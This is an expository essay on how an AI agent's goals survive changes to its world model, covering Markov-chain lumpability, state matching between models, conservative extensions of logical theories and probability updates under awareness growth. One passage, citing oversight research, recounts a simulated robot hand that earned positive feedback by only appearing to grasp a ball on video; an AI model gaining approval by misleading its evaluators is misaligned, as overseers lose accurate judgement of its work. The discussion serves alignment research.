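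For a model without actions, the condition on moves is called ordinary lumpability. It applies to Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one. The condition requires any two states in the same group to have the same total probability of moving to each group (Michel and Siegle, 2024, *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*).

Suppose a jar has three possible states: empty (a), ordinary water (b1) and heavy water (b2). An empty jar stays empty. Each day, a jar of water has a 0.4 chance of being emptied, whichever kind it holds, so merging b1 and b2 into "water" is exact.

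Now suppose the staff are more careful with heavy water and empty it with probability 0.1. The merged model uses one probability for both kinds of water, and if the two kinds are equally likely at the start, the natural choice is the average, 0.25. If the jar in fact holds ordinary water, both models give "the jar holds water" a probability of 1 today, but for tomorrow the detailed model gives it 0.6 and the merged model 0.75. The event keeps its meaning, since "water" still covers both kinds and nothing else, but its probability for tomorrow changes.

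Starting from an even mixture only delays the problem:

| Day | Probability of water, detailed model | Probability of water, merged model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.177 | 0.056 |

By day 10 most of the surviving jars contain heavy water, which people rarely throw away, but the merged model still applies the old average. So a stable event can have the right probability at one moment and the wrong one later. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved that the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting mixture if and only if the grouping is ordinarily lumpable.

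Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* that putting all the states into a single group always satisfies lumpability, but the resulting model is useless. Requiring equivalent states to give the same observations rules out this grouping whenever the agent can see some difference between the states.

Some groupings that aren't lumpable still work for one particular starting mixture. In an example from Michel and Siegle, states 2 and 3 form a group. State 2 never moves to state 1, while state 3 does so with probability 4/9. If state 3 starts out three times as likely as state 2, that ratio holds at every later step, and a merged model that moves from the group to state 1 with probability 1/3 is always right. If the chain starts in state 2, the merged model is wrong at the first step. Such a grouping is a weak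 basis for an agent's goal, because the agent's own actions can change the mixture.

The mixture inside a merged state also matters when nothing changes over time. In *Refinment and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks*, Chang and Fung (2013) consider a network in which the type of a military unit affects whether a vehicle is present, and the vehicle affects what a sensor detects. A vehicle on good terrain shows a certain feature with probability 0.45. One vehicle in five is a tank and the rest are trucks, so if tanks show the feature with probability 0.9, trucks must show it with probability 0.3375 to keep the average at 0.45. That average holds for every type of unit only if they all have the same share of tanks. If the shares differ, the probability that a vehicle shows the feature depends on the unit type, and merging tanks and trucks changes other probabilities in the network unless the modeller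 adds a direct connection from the unit to the sensor.

### When the match is only approximate

Models built at different times rarely match exactly, so it helps to know how fast an error can grow. Michel and Siegle show that if the merged model starts with the right mixture, the sum of its errors over all states grows by at most a fixed amount per step. For the jar with careful staff, this amount is 0.15 a day. The error for a single event is at most half of the sum, so the probability of "water" could be wrong by up to 0.75 after ten days. The actual error is 0.12, well below this bound.

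*A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation* (2017) supplies some of the justification that de Blanc's reader asked for. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to score ways of merging states. If the score is 0, the merged process is a Markov chain. When no exact merger exists, the paper connects the score to an approximate form of bisimulation. This supports using the divergence to measure how well two models predict each other, though a small prediction error can still be a large error about the goal.

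### When two links fit equally well

Suppose the staff again empty both kinds of water with probability 0.4, and the two kinds look the same. Swapping "ordinary" and "heavy" then leaves every probability in the model unchanged. This symmetry is a problem for an agent that has to match individual states, although symmetry can also help simplify a model. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026), for example, uses the symmetries of a graph to find states that can be merged.

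Suppose a program learns a new model of the jar and numbers its states 1, 2 and 3. State 1 is clearly "empty", because it never changes. State 2 could be ordinary water and state 3 heavy water, or the other way round. De Blanc's total is 0 for both links. If the goal gives heavy water a utility of 1, one link assigns that utility to state 2 and the other to state 3.

The method doesn't reveal that there is a tie. If both maps split each kind of water evenly between the two candidates, translating a state to the other model and back would mix up two kinds that never turn into each other. This adds 0.42 to the total for each kind in each direction. A definite answer therefore scores better, and which one the search finds depends on its random starting values. Running the search many times and comparing the results would expose the tie, and the agent could then ask for help before acting.

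A similar tie can occur in the corridor if someone replaces the robot's motors and sensors. Suppose the new motors are labelled A and B, and the new sensor reports only "end" or "middle". A might move the robot left and B right, or the reverse. Both links fit the corridor perfectly, but they send the robot to opposite ends.

Rosas and colleagues show how much of this ambiguity careful modelling can remove. When two models generate the same observations, merging equivalent states in each can produce smaller models that don't match. But if both models are predictive, meaning their states contain only information available from past actions and observations, merging produces the same smallest model, apart from the names of the states. Any two states in this smallest model differ in what they predict, so if both models use the same labels for actions and observations, there is only one way to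 match their merged states.

This smallest model removes the ambiguity, but it also drops every distinction that no sequence of actions and observations could reveal. If the agent has no test that separates heavy water from ordinary water, the two become one state, and a goal that concerns only heavy water no longer refers to any event in the model.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation faces a similar problem. He imagines a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any the linguist knows. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but that requires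 a translation of "same", which can be adjusted to fit any of the three. Quine concluded that what people say and do can't determine a single correct translation. His argument doesn't depend on symmetry, because changes in the translation of some words can make up for changes in others.

This matters less for a goal about events than for a goal that counts objects. "There is a rabbit here" and "there are attached rabbit parts here" are true in the same states, so they are the same event, which keeps its meaning and probability under either translation. But suppose an agent is told to produce as many gavagai as possible. If the word means "rabbit", the agent should prefer three rabbits that live for a year each to one that lives for ten years. If it means "rabbit stage", the agent should prefer the single long-lived rabbit.

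Quine also made the still controversial claim that two acceptable translations can differ in what a whole sentence conveys, which would affect events too. The linguist has to infer probabilities from behaviour, but an agent translating its own old model can inspect all of that model's probabilities. This doesn't help it choose between translations in cases like the two kinds of water, where all the probabilities agree.

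### What breaks the tie

The simplest way to find the link is to use shared observations, and a single one can match many states at once. Suppose the robot with new motors sees a lamp that is at the right end of the corridor in both models. The robot can now tell which end is which. It can then learn which motor moves it right by checking which one brings it closer to the lamp, and identify every other square by counting steps.

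If passive observation isn't enough, the agent can intervene. Heavy water freezes at about 3.8°C and ordinary water at 0°C, so cooling a jar to 2°C distinguishes them. Once both models include this action and its results, only one of the two links fits. The old model must already predict the test's outcome, or the agent will learn that states 2 and 3 differ but not which one is heavy water.

A designer could also define the goal by such a test from the start. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes agents that don't perceive their reward directly but can estimate it at any time through an experiment, which may have drawbacks. For the jar, the goal could be "a liquid that would freeze at 2°C". Like a goal stated in raw inputs, this goal needs no link between hidden states, but it depends on how well the experiment identifies what the designer wants. Benzene freezes at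 5.5°C, so a jar of benzene would count as a success.

People can also label cases. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when such feedback is enough. They assume that a person scores a situation by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much they value it, then adding up the results. Suppose the features are litres of ordinary water and litres of heavy water, and someone scores a tank with one litre of each as 1. The person might value only ordinary water, only heavy water, or both at half a point per litre. If they then score a tank with two litres of ordinary water and one of heavy water as 2, only the first explanation fits.

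In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur can be made by adding multiples of the cases that people judge. If every tank held equal amounts of the two liquids, the first label would have been enough. The person's values would still be uncertain, but each possible tank would get the same score under every remaining explanation.

This result depends on knowing what the person believed about each case. Lang and Forré mention a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so people gave it positive feedback. A program that links this feedback to the hand's true position will learn the wrong goal, while one that links it to what the viewers thought they saw can learn that grasping is good. Lang and Forré show that the program doesn't need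 the person's exact list of features, as long as a linear formula consistent with the person's beliefs translates the program's features into the person's. Their work is theoretical and leaves practical tests to later research.

Labels also can't settle cases on which people have no view. Participants in a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* disagreed about whether a concept such as "the diamond is still there" has a true boundary for a method to find. One argued that without such a boundary there would be no correct answers, so no safety guarantee could apply. Another replied that the boundary need not cover every case. If something takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, whether it is the same diamond can stay open. The second view seems more workable, provided the agent treats an open case as a reason not to act. People could then settle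 the link for "empty" and "ordinary water" and leave the emulsion unassigned until someone decides whether it counts as water.

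## When does a new theory leave the meaning of old statements alone?

If an agent's new model keeps all the old words and only adds new ones, the agent doesn't need to search for a link between the two models. "The jar holds water" is a sentence in both, but it may not mean the same thing in both, because assumptions about the new words can have consequences for the old ones. Logicians test for this by asking whether the new theory is a conservative extension of the old one. A theory here is a set of axioms, and the basic test doesn't involve probabilities.

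### Two forms of the test

A theorem is any sentence that follows from a theory's axioms. A larger theory is a conservative extension of a smaller one, in the deductive sense, if it keeps the old axioms and proves no new theorems in the old vocabulary. It can still prove new theorems that use the new words.

The other form of the test uses structures, each consisting of some objects and a choice of which objects each word applies to. A structure corresponds to a state of a world model. A sentence corresponds to an event, because it is true in some structures and false in others. Logicians call a structure a "model" of a theory if all the theory's axioms are true in it. An extension is conservative in the model-theoretic sense if we can expand every model of the old theory into a model of the new one by choosing what the new words apply to, without changing the objects or what the old words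 apply to.

*Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) shows why the model-theoretic form of conservative extension is at least as strong as the deductive form. Suppose the new theory proves a sentence A in the old vocabulary. Under the model-theoretic form, any structure the old theory allows can be expanded into one the new theory allows. A is true in the expanded structure, and since A contains only old words, it was already true before the expansion. So A is true in every structure the old theory allows, which makes it a theorem of the old theory.

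Suppose the old theory has one axiom, "nothing is both water and oil". Adding "heavy water is water" passes both forms of the test, because in any old structure we can let "heavy water" apply to nothing. A full definition of a new word in old terms also passes, because the definition determines what the word applies to.

If we instead add a word Z with the axioms "all water is Z" and "all Z is oil", the two axioms together prove that all water is oil, a statement that doesn't mention Z. With the old axiom, they prove that there is no water. Either axiom alone is harmless, because Z can apply to exactly the water under the first and to nothing under the second. Two programmers could therefore each add one axiom, check it successfully against the old theory, and still produce a merged theory that fails the same check.

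### Arithmetic with a word for "true"

The two forms give different answers when some old structures have no expansion but no theorem in the old vocabulary rules them out. The best-known example starts from Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Its most powerful axioms are the induction axioms: for any property the vocabulary can express, if 0 has it, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Logicians also assign a code number to each sentence, which lets PA express claims about sentences, such as "no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1".

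Now add the word "true", with axioms that follow the way sentences are built:

- An equation is true if and only if its two sides have the same value.
- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- "A and B" is true if and only if both A and B are true.
- "Every number has property A" is true if and only if "n has property A" is true for each number n.

Logicians call the resulting theory CT⁻. The minus sign means that induction still applies only to properties expressed without the word "true". *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018) traces to Krajewski, Kotlarski and Lachlan the main result that CT⁻ proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't already prove.

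CT⁻ nevertheless fails the model-theoretic test. PA allows structures that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "non-standard" numbers larger than all of these. Some of the extra numbers code sentences of non-standard length, and "true" must apply consistently to these too. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) cites the theorem that this is possible only if the structure is recursively saturated. That means that whenever a program can list some conditions, and any finite number of them can hold of one number together, some number meets them all. Some non-standard structures lack this property, such as those in which every number is the only one that fits some description in the language of arithmetic. A program can list the conditions "does not fit the first such description", "does not fit the second", and so on. For any finite number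 of these conditions, some number meets them all, but no number meets the whole list, so nobody can add "true" to such a structure.

*Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) sketches why CT⁻ is still conservative in the deductive sense. The proof starts with any structure that satisfies PA and enlarges it without changing which arithmetical sentences are true. It then chooses what "true" applies to in the larger structure so that the rules hold for every formula of the original one. This step is repeated endlessly, each time keeping the earlier choices and covering the formulas that the last enlargement introduced. Combining all the stages gives a structure where the rules hold for every formula. CT⁻ therefore can't prove an arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't. Such a sentence would be false in some structure that satisfies PA, and it would still be false in the enlarged structure, where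 everything CT⁻ proves must be true.

Things change if induction also applies to properties that mention truth. The new theory can then reason as follows:

1. Every axiom of PA is true. For an induction axiom about a property A, this follows from induction on "it is true that n has property A".
2. The rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, everything that PA proves is true.
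4. "0 = 1" is not true, so PA does not prove it.

The conclusion, that PA is consistent, is a sentence about numbers in the old vocabulary. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove it unless PA is inconsistent. So the extension is no longer conservative in either sense, although every added axiom mentions truth.

Logicians know fairly precisely how much induction we can add before conservativity fails. It still holds if we add induction for "it is true that n has property A", where A is any arithmetical formula. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* states this theorem, as does *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025). The added induction supplies step 1 but not step 3. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) shows that if "true" treats expressions with equal values alike, conservativity fails even when the added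 induction covers only properties that we can check by searching up to a fixed limit.

According to *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026), truth stays conservative over ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, even when the axiom of separation covers properties defined using truth. Separation picks out the members of a set that have a given property, which provides enough induction for step 3. But the theory can't prove that all of ZF's axioms are true, so the argument fails at step 1.

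These results matter to philosophers because deflationists hold that "true" has no content of its own. *Notes on bounded induction* explains that a word without content should not lead to new theorems about numbers. By that standard, the composition rules seem to give "true" no content until induction is added.

### What a computer can check

Conservativity has practical uses in medicine and biology, where researchers maintain large formal vocabularies called ontologies. One of them, SNOMED CT, has more than 300,000 concept names. Someone who adds 50 more wants to know that unrelated existing names still behave as before.

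These ontologies use description logics, which are restricted languages for sentences of the form "every C is a D". In *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter determined how hard the deductive test is for the basic language ALC. In *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, Lutz, Walther and Wolter did the same for stronger languages and showed that no program can decide the model-theoretic form for ALC. In *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, Lutz and Wolter studied EL, a weaker language that many medical ontologies use.

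| Language | What it can express | Deductive form | Model-theoretic form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EL | "and", "is linked to some C" | ExpTime-complete | undecidable |
| ALC | also "or", "not", "is linked only to Cs" | 2ExpTime-complete | undecidable |
| ALCQI | also numbers of links, and links in reverse | 2ExpTime-complete | undecidable |
| ALCQIO | also names for individual objects | undecidable | undecidable |

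"ExpTime-complete" means that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the theories, like 2ⁿ. "2ExpTime-complete" means that it grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. "Undecidable" means that no program gives the right answer in every case. Names make the problem especially hard. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) shows that one name in the added axioms, such as "jar 7", raises the difficulty for ALC to at least a triple exponential.

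Small changes to large theories are easier to check. For ALC, Ghilardi and colleagues give a method whose running time is exponential in the size of the old theory and doubly exponential only in the size of the added axioms. Botoeva and colleagues describe a polynomial-time test for EL theories without circular definitions. SNOMED CT is such a theory, or close to one. The program CEX uses the test to list the concept names that a change has affected.

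A test for whether a new theory proves anything new in the old vocabulary checks only sentences that the test's language can express. In an example from Lutz and Wolter, the old theory includes the axiom that every human eats something. The new theory adds the word "food", with axioms that every human eats some food and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. In EL, the new theory proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. In ALC, it proves that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian, which EL can't express because it lacks "only". An agent whose goal is "a crate that holds only water" would therefore need the ALC test.

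### The witness concept

When an extension fails, the method of Ghilardi and colleagues also produces a witness concept, a description in the old vocabulary that something could satisfy under the old theory but nothing can satisfy under the new one. In their example, an ontology describes a web service that takes at least one integer and at least one array as input. A developer adds that the service also takes a user ID, and that user IDs are neither integers nor arrays. The witness is "this service, with only integers and arrays as inputs". The addition makes such a service impossible, and the developer has to decide whether they intended that.

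The search for a witness builds up descriptions in stages:

1. For each old description of a single object, list all the ways to complete it that satisfy the new axioms.
2. If a list is empty, the description is a witness, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, link objects to ones already described, such as a service to its inputs, and work out the lists for these larger descriptions.
4. Stop if a list is empty or if no new pairing of an object's description with a list appears. In the second case, the extension is conservative.

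There are finitely many such pairings, so the search always ends. The web service passes the first stage because a description of the service alone allows a user ID. The list becomes empty once the description limits the inputs to integers and arrays.

A witness may be too long to read. In ALC, the shortest one can be triply exponential in the size of the theories. Even in EL, Botoeva and colleagues use a binary counter to construct examples where five digits are enough to make the shortest witness billions of symbols long. Much of that length is repetition, and by my count the witness has fewer than a hundred distinct parts.

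Recent work studies how to write down exactly what a new theory implies in the old vocabulary. Logicians call this summary a uniform interpolant. As *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) explains, an extension is conservative exactly when the old theory is already such a summary. But a finite summary doesn't always exist. Suppose the new axioms are "every crate is a Z" and "every Z contains a Z". They imply that a crate contains something, which contains something, and so on forever, and no finite list of axioms without Z captures exactly this. In *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics*, Jung, Kołodziejski and Wolter (2026) proved that for a family of languages with names for individuals, no program can always determine whether a summary exists.

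### Theorems and reference

A conservative change to a theory leaves the theorems in the old vocabulary the same, but it can still change what an event means. Suppose people start to call oil "water" and water "oil". The axiom "nothing is both water and oil" is still true and the theorems are the same, but "the jar holds water" is now true of different jars. A change can also fail to be conservative without changing any meanings. A chemist who learns that oil floats on water may add this as a new theorem in the old vocabulary and still use every word as before.

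The test also doesn't apply when someone drops an old axiom. If an emulsion counts as both water and oil, the discovery of emulsions removes the axiom "nothing is both water and oil", so the new theory doesn't extend the old one. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* describes a more general comparison called the logical difference, which is the set of sentences in a chosen vocabulary that one theory proves and the other doesn't. This would reveal the lost axiom, but not whether people had been wrong about water or had started using the word for something else.

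In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientific revolutions often change what words refer to. He rejected the usual view that Newton's mechanics is a special case of Einstein's at low speeds. Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can turn into energy, so Kuhn held that "mass" refers to different quantities in the two theories, even where their measurements agree. On this view, deriving Newton's equations from Einstein's doesn't recover what Newton meant by them.

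In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed causal theories of reference, which make meaning depend much less on theory. According to Putnam, "water" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people use the word for. People who believed that water was an element were therefore wrong about water, rather than right about some other substance. On this account, a word can keep its reference after almost any axiom is dropped. The weakness of the account is that every sample belongs to several kinds. A glass of water is a sample of a liquid and of a hydrogen compound, and it contains traces of heavy water, so the sample alone doesn't settle whether a jar of pure heavy water counts as water.

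Hartry Field proposed a third answer in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Relativity has two quantities that could be Newton's "mass". Proper mass doesn't depend on how a body moves, while relativistic mass is the body's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light. A body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at 60% of the speed of light. Each quantity fits some of what Newtonians believed:

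| Newtonian belief | Proper mass | Relativistic mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| mass is the same for every observer | true | false |
| of two bodies at the same speed, the one with more mass takes more force to speed up equally | true | true |

The belief that masses add also distinguishes proper mass from relativistic mass. *Forces on Fields* (2017) points out that adding the proper masses of a gas's particles doesn't give the proper mass of the gas. If two bodies, each with a proper mass of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions at 60% of the speed of light, the proper mass of the pair is 2.5 kg, which is the sum of their relativistic masses.

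Field argued that Newton's use of "mass" didn't determine whether he meant proper mass or relativistic mass, so the word partly referred to each. A sentence is then true if true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. On this view, later physicists narrowed the word's reference without changing the subject entirely. John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that proper mass is the better candidate. If we formulate both Newtonian and relativistic mechanics in four-dimensional spacetime, momentum is proper mass times velocity in each, which removes the main reason for choosing relativistic mass.

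Field's rule is useful for a revised world model, whoever is right about Newton. In the new model of the jar, "water" could include or exclude the emulsion. "The jar holds water" is true on both readings with probability 0.47, false on both with probability 0.45, and unsettled with probability 0.08. An agent could rely on the settled cases and ask about the emulsion. However, the rule needs a list of candidate readings, and that list comes from the new theory, so Newton could not have named the two quantities.

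### Adding probabilities

A probabilistic version of conservativity would require the new probabilities, restricted to old sentences, to equal the old ones:

P′(A) = P(A) for every sentence A in the old vocabulary.

This again extends a probability space, with sentences in place of sets of states. Ordinary deductive conservativity determines whether the extension is always possible. If the new theory proves an old sentence A, then P′(A) must be 1, so an agent that had given A a lower probability must raise it. In the jar, the two axioms about Z would force the agent to lower the probability of water from 0.5 to 0. If the new theory is conservative, the agent can keep any probabilities that were consistent with the old theory and add the new sentences one at a time, giving each a probability within the limits that the earlier ones allow.

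Old sentences can keep their probabilities without the model-theoretic form of conservativity. An agent can add CT⁻ to arithmetic without changing the probability of any arithmetical sentence, even if it was certain of a structure that can't be expanded to a model of CT⁻. It has to move its confidence to another structure in which the same arithmetical sentences are true.

An agent can keep its old probabilities when the new theory is conservative, but it might not. The agent that raised its probability for water from 1/3 to 1/2 after learning about heavy water did so even though the distinction it added was conservative. Whether that change was rational is a separate question.

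The equation also has to hold for each action the agent might take. Suppose an agent is certain that a jar contains no water. It could adopt both axioms about Z without changing the probability of any sentence about the jar's present contents. But if it considers filling the jar from a tap, its old model predicts that the jar will contain water, while its new model rules that out.

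## Should an event keep its probability when new possibilities come to light?

When an agent splits "water" into ordinary and heavy water, should it still give water the same probability? Philosophers and economists discuss this question about rational belief under the name "awareness growth", which covers any change in which someone starts to consider possibilities they had never thought of. Most of their examples assume that meanings stay fixed. "Tenant" and "tails" refer to the same situations as before, and the dispute is about how likely those situations should now seem.

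### Why conditioning gives no answer

Conditionalization is a rule for updating probabilities when an agent learns that an event E is true. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) divides the rule into two parts. E gets probability 1, and every probability conditional on E stays the same. Both parts require the old model to contain E with a probability above 0. Suppose an agent has considered only that a jar might hold water, oil or nothing, and then thinks of mercury for the first time. Its old model contains no such event to condition on, because the agent has learned that its list of possibilities was too short, not whether the jar holds mercury.

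An agent who has never thought of mercury has no view on whether it is present, so it would be wrong to say they gave it probability 0 all along. As Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, someone who gives an event probability 0 is certain that it is false and would bet everything they own against it. Assigning probability 0 also wouldn't help the agent update, since conditionalization can never raise a probability from 0.

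### Bradley's two rules

The philosopher Richard Bradley proposed a rule for each kind of growth in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). In his example, you think that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold. Then you realise that it could also be humid or not, which is a refinement. If "cold and cloudy" had probability 0.2, Bradley says it should still have 0.2, now divided between humid and not humid. Discovering a finer distinction gives you no reason to change the probabilities of the original categories.

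Now suppose you think of mist instead, which excludes all four kinds of weather on your list. This is an expansion, so the old probabilities have to shrink to make room. Bradley's rule is that their ratios should stay the same. If "rainy and cold" had probability 0.4 and "snowy and cold" 0.1, the first must remain four times as likely as the second. If mist gets 0.2, they fall to 0.32 and 0.08.

Giving mercury a probability of 0.1 would therefore lower water from 0.5 to 0.45, oil from 0.3 to 0.27 and "empty" from 0.2 to 0.18. Each of these events keeps its meaning but loses a tenth of its probability. Their probabilities conditional on the old list being right don't change. If the jar doesn't hold mercury, the probability of water is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5, as before.

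### Reverse Bayesianism

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had already reached much the same rule in 2013, starting from people's choices. In their framework, a state specifies what would result from each available act. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate a later version with a drug company choosing between two research programmes. Each programme could produce a treatment for condition Y or fail, so there are four states. If the company realises that either programme might instead produce a treatment for condition Z, there are nine. The rule says that for any two of the four old states s and t,

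π₀(s) / π₀(t) = π₁(s) / π₁(t),

where π₀ gives the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ the probabilities after it. Karni and Vierø called this reverse Bayesianism because ordinary learning removes states, while here the set of states grows.

They derive the rule from axioms about preferences. At each level of awareness, the person's choices must maximise expected utility. As their awareness grows, their attitude to known risks must stay the same, and so must their preferences conditional on the old states. The last requirement fixes the ratios between the old states' probabilities. If winning £1 in state s is worth as much to someone as winning £2 in state t, they regard s as twice as likely as t. If they stay indifferent between these prizes as their awareness grows, they must still regard s as twice as likely. The derivation shows what following the rule commits a person to, but anyone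 who doubts that the ratio should stay fixed has the same reason to doubt the last axiom.

Economists have since relaxed some of the assumptions. Karni and Vierø showed in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2015) that the rule follows from axioms weaker than those of expected utility, under which choices still reflect definite probabilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out some of the old states as well as add new ones.

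The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new state should get. Mercury could get 0.1 or 0.6, and 0.6 would leave water with 0.2, oil with 0.12 and "empty" with 0.08. The ratios between these three are the same in both cases, but a buyer who wants water should pay less than half as much for the jar in the second case. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, narrow the choice by adding an assumption, act independence.

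### Two cases with the same form

Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) gives two counterexamples. In the first, The Other Tenant, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since you know Bob is a tenant, you also give "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that the flat might have another tenant.

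In the second, The Other Tails, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so "tails" and "the lion lands face up" each have probability 0.5. Then you realise some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives plausible probabilities before and after each discovery.

| The Other Tenant | Before | After | The Other Tails | Before | After |
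| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| another tenant | none | 0.2 | Stonehenge | none | 0.1 |
| a tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we apply reverse Bayesianism to every event in the first case, the new possibility gets a probability of 0. "A tenant" and "Bob" started out equal, so they have to stay equal, which leaves no probability for another tenant. The result is the same if we limit the rule to events that exclude each other. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every possibility, so they must stay at 0.5 each. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob must stay at 0.5 too, and the other tenant gets 0. By the same argument, Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.

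In the flat, the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob should stay the same. For the coin, the ratio between heads and tails should stay the same, because a different engraving doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails up. But if we replace "landlord" with "heads", "Bob" with "lion", "another tenant" with "Stonehenge" and "a tenant" with "tails", the first case has the same original probabilities and logical relations as the second. A rule that uses only this information must treat the two cases alike, so in at least one of them it will be wrong about which events keep their probability.

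A larger old model might distinguish the cases if, for example, it included a long record of earlier tosses. But the agent would then need to know which of its beliefs were reasons for which others. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 because the coin is symmetric, which doesn't depend on the engraving. Its 0.5 for the landlord assumes that two people might be singing, and the new possibility undermines that assumption.

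It is more natural to say that "a tenant is singing" was always true in the same situations, some of which you had overlooked, than to say that its meaning changed once there could be two tenants. On that reading, all the old events in the table keep their meaning. Heads and tails also keep their probability, but none of the old events in the flat example does. Someone might defend reverse Bayesianism by saying that the meaning of "a tenant" did change, so the rule no longer applies to it. Mahtani warns that if every growth in awareness changed the meaning of every event, the rule would never apply to anything.

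Whether "the jar holds a liquid" should keep its probability depends on where that probability came from. Suppose the old model gave it 0.8 by adding the probabilities of water and oil, the only liquids it listed. If the agent then adds mercury at 0.1 and keeps the other ratios, "liquid" rises to 0.82 and "empty" falls to 0.18. But suppose the 0.8 came from shaking many jars on the same shelf and hearing liquid in four out of five. Then "liquid" should stay at 0.8 and "empty" at 0.2, and only water and oil should lose probability to mercury. If an empty jar is worth 1 unit of utility to the agent and a full one is worth nothing, the agent should choose the jar over a sure 0.19 units in the second case but not in the first.

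### When a new possibility is also evidence

Steele and Stefánsson doubted the rule for other reasons. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they might be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, even though you had already considered both and have seen nothing new.

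A similar change can happen in a refinement. Suppose a cinema is showing a foreign-language film, which you think is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that the language could be easy or hard. You think the owner has simple tastes, so you put the probability of easy language at 0.8. If you expect 70% of films in easy language to be thrillers, but only 40% of those in hard language, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. The event's probability changes even though its meaning stays the same. "Thriller" still covers the same films, and every new state falls under exactly one old state, so there is no doubt about how the old and new states are linked.

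One could split this change into two steps, first adding the new distinction without altering any old probability, then revising the probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the second step would be a change of mind that nothing prompts. Their own proposal is to restrict reverse Bayesianism to growth that is "evidentially irrelevant" to the two events A and B. Let N be the event that at least one of the new propositions is true. The growth is irrelevant if A and B are both incompatible with N, or if

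P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B),

where P⁺ gives the new probabilities.

The restriction works for the flat example. "Landlord" and "Bob" are both incompatible with "another tenant", so the ratio of their probabilities must stay the same. "Landlord" and "a tenant" fail both tests, because if another tenant is singing, "landlord" is certainly false and "a tenant" is certainly true. Their ratio may therefore change, which allows the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the table. But the restriction also requires heads and lion to keep their ratio, since both are incompatible with Stonehenge. Stonehenge can then get a positive probability only if heads falls below 0.5, which is the wrong answer. Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction will work, though she notes that Steele and Stefánsson didn't design theirs for cases like these.

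In the cinema example, the restriction has no effect. Every film has either easy or hard language, so N is certain, and the formula only tests whether the new ratio equals the old one. The rule then amounts to "keep the ratio if you have kept the ratio". An agent can use the formula to describe a revision after making it, but not to decide how to make one.

Steele and Stefánsson also considered a weaker principle that doesn't mention ratios. It requires the new probabilities, conditional on the old list of possibilities being complete, to equal the old ones, as they did for water once mercury was ruled out. In a refinement the old list was already complete, so the principle would leave every old probability unchanged, and the cinema example counts against that. They leave open whether someone could rationally violate the principle in an expansion.

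### Attitudes to things nobody has considered

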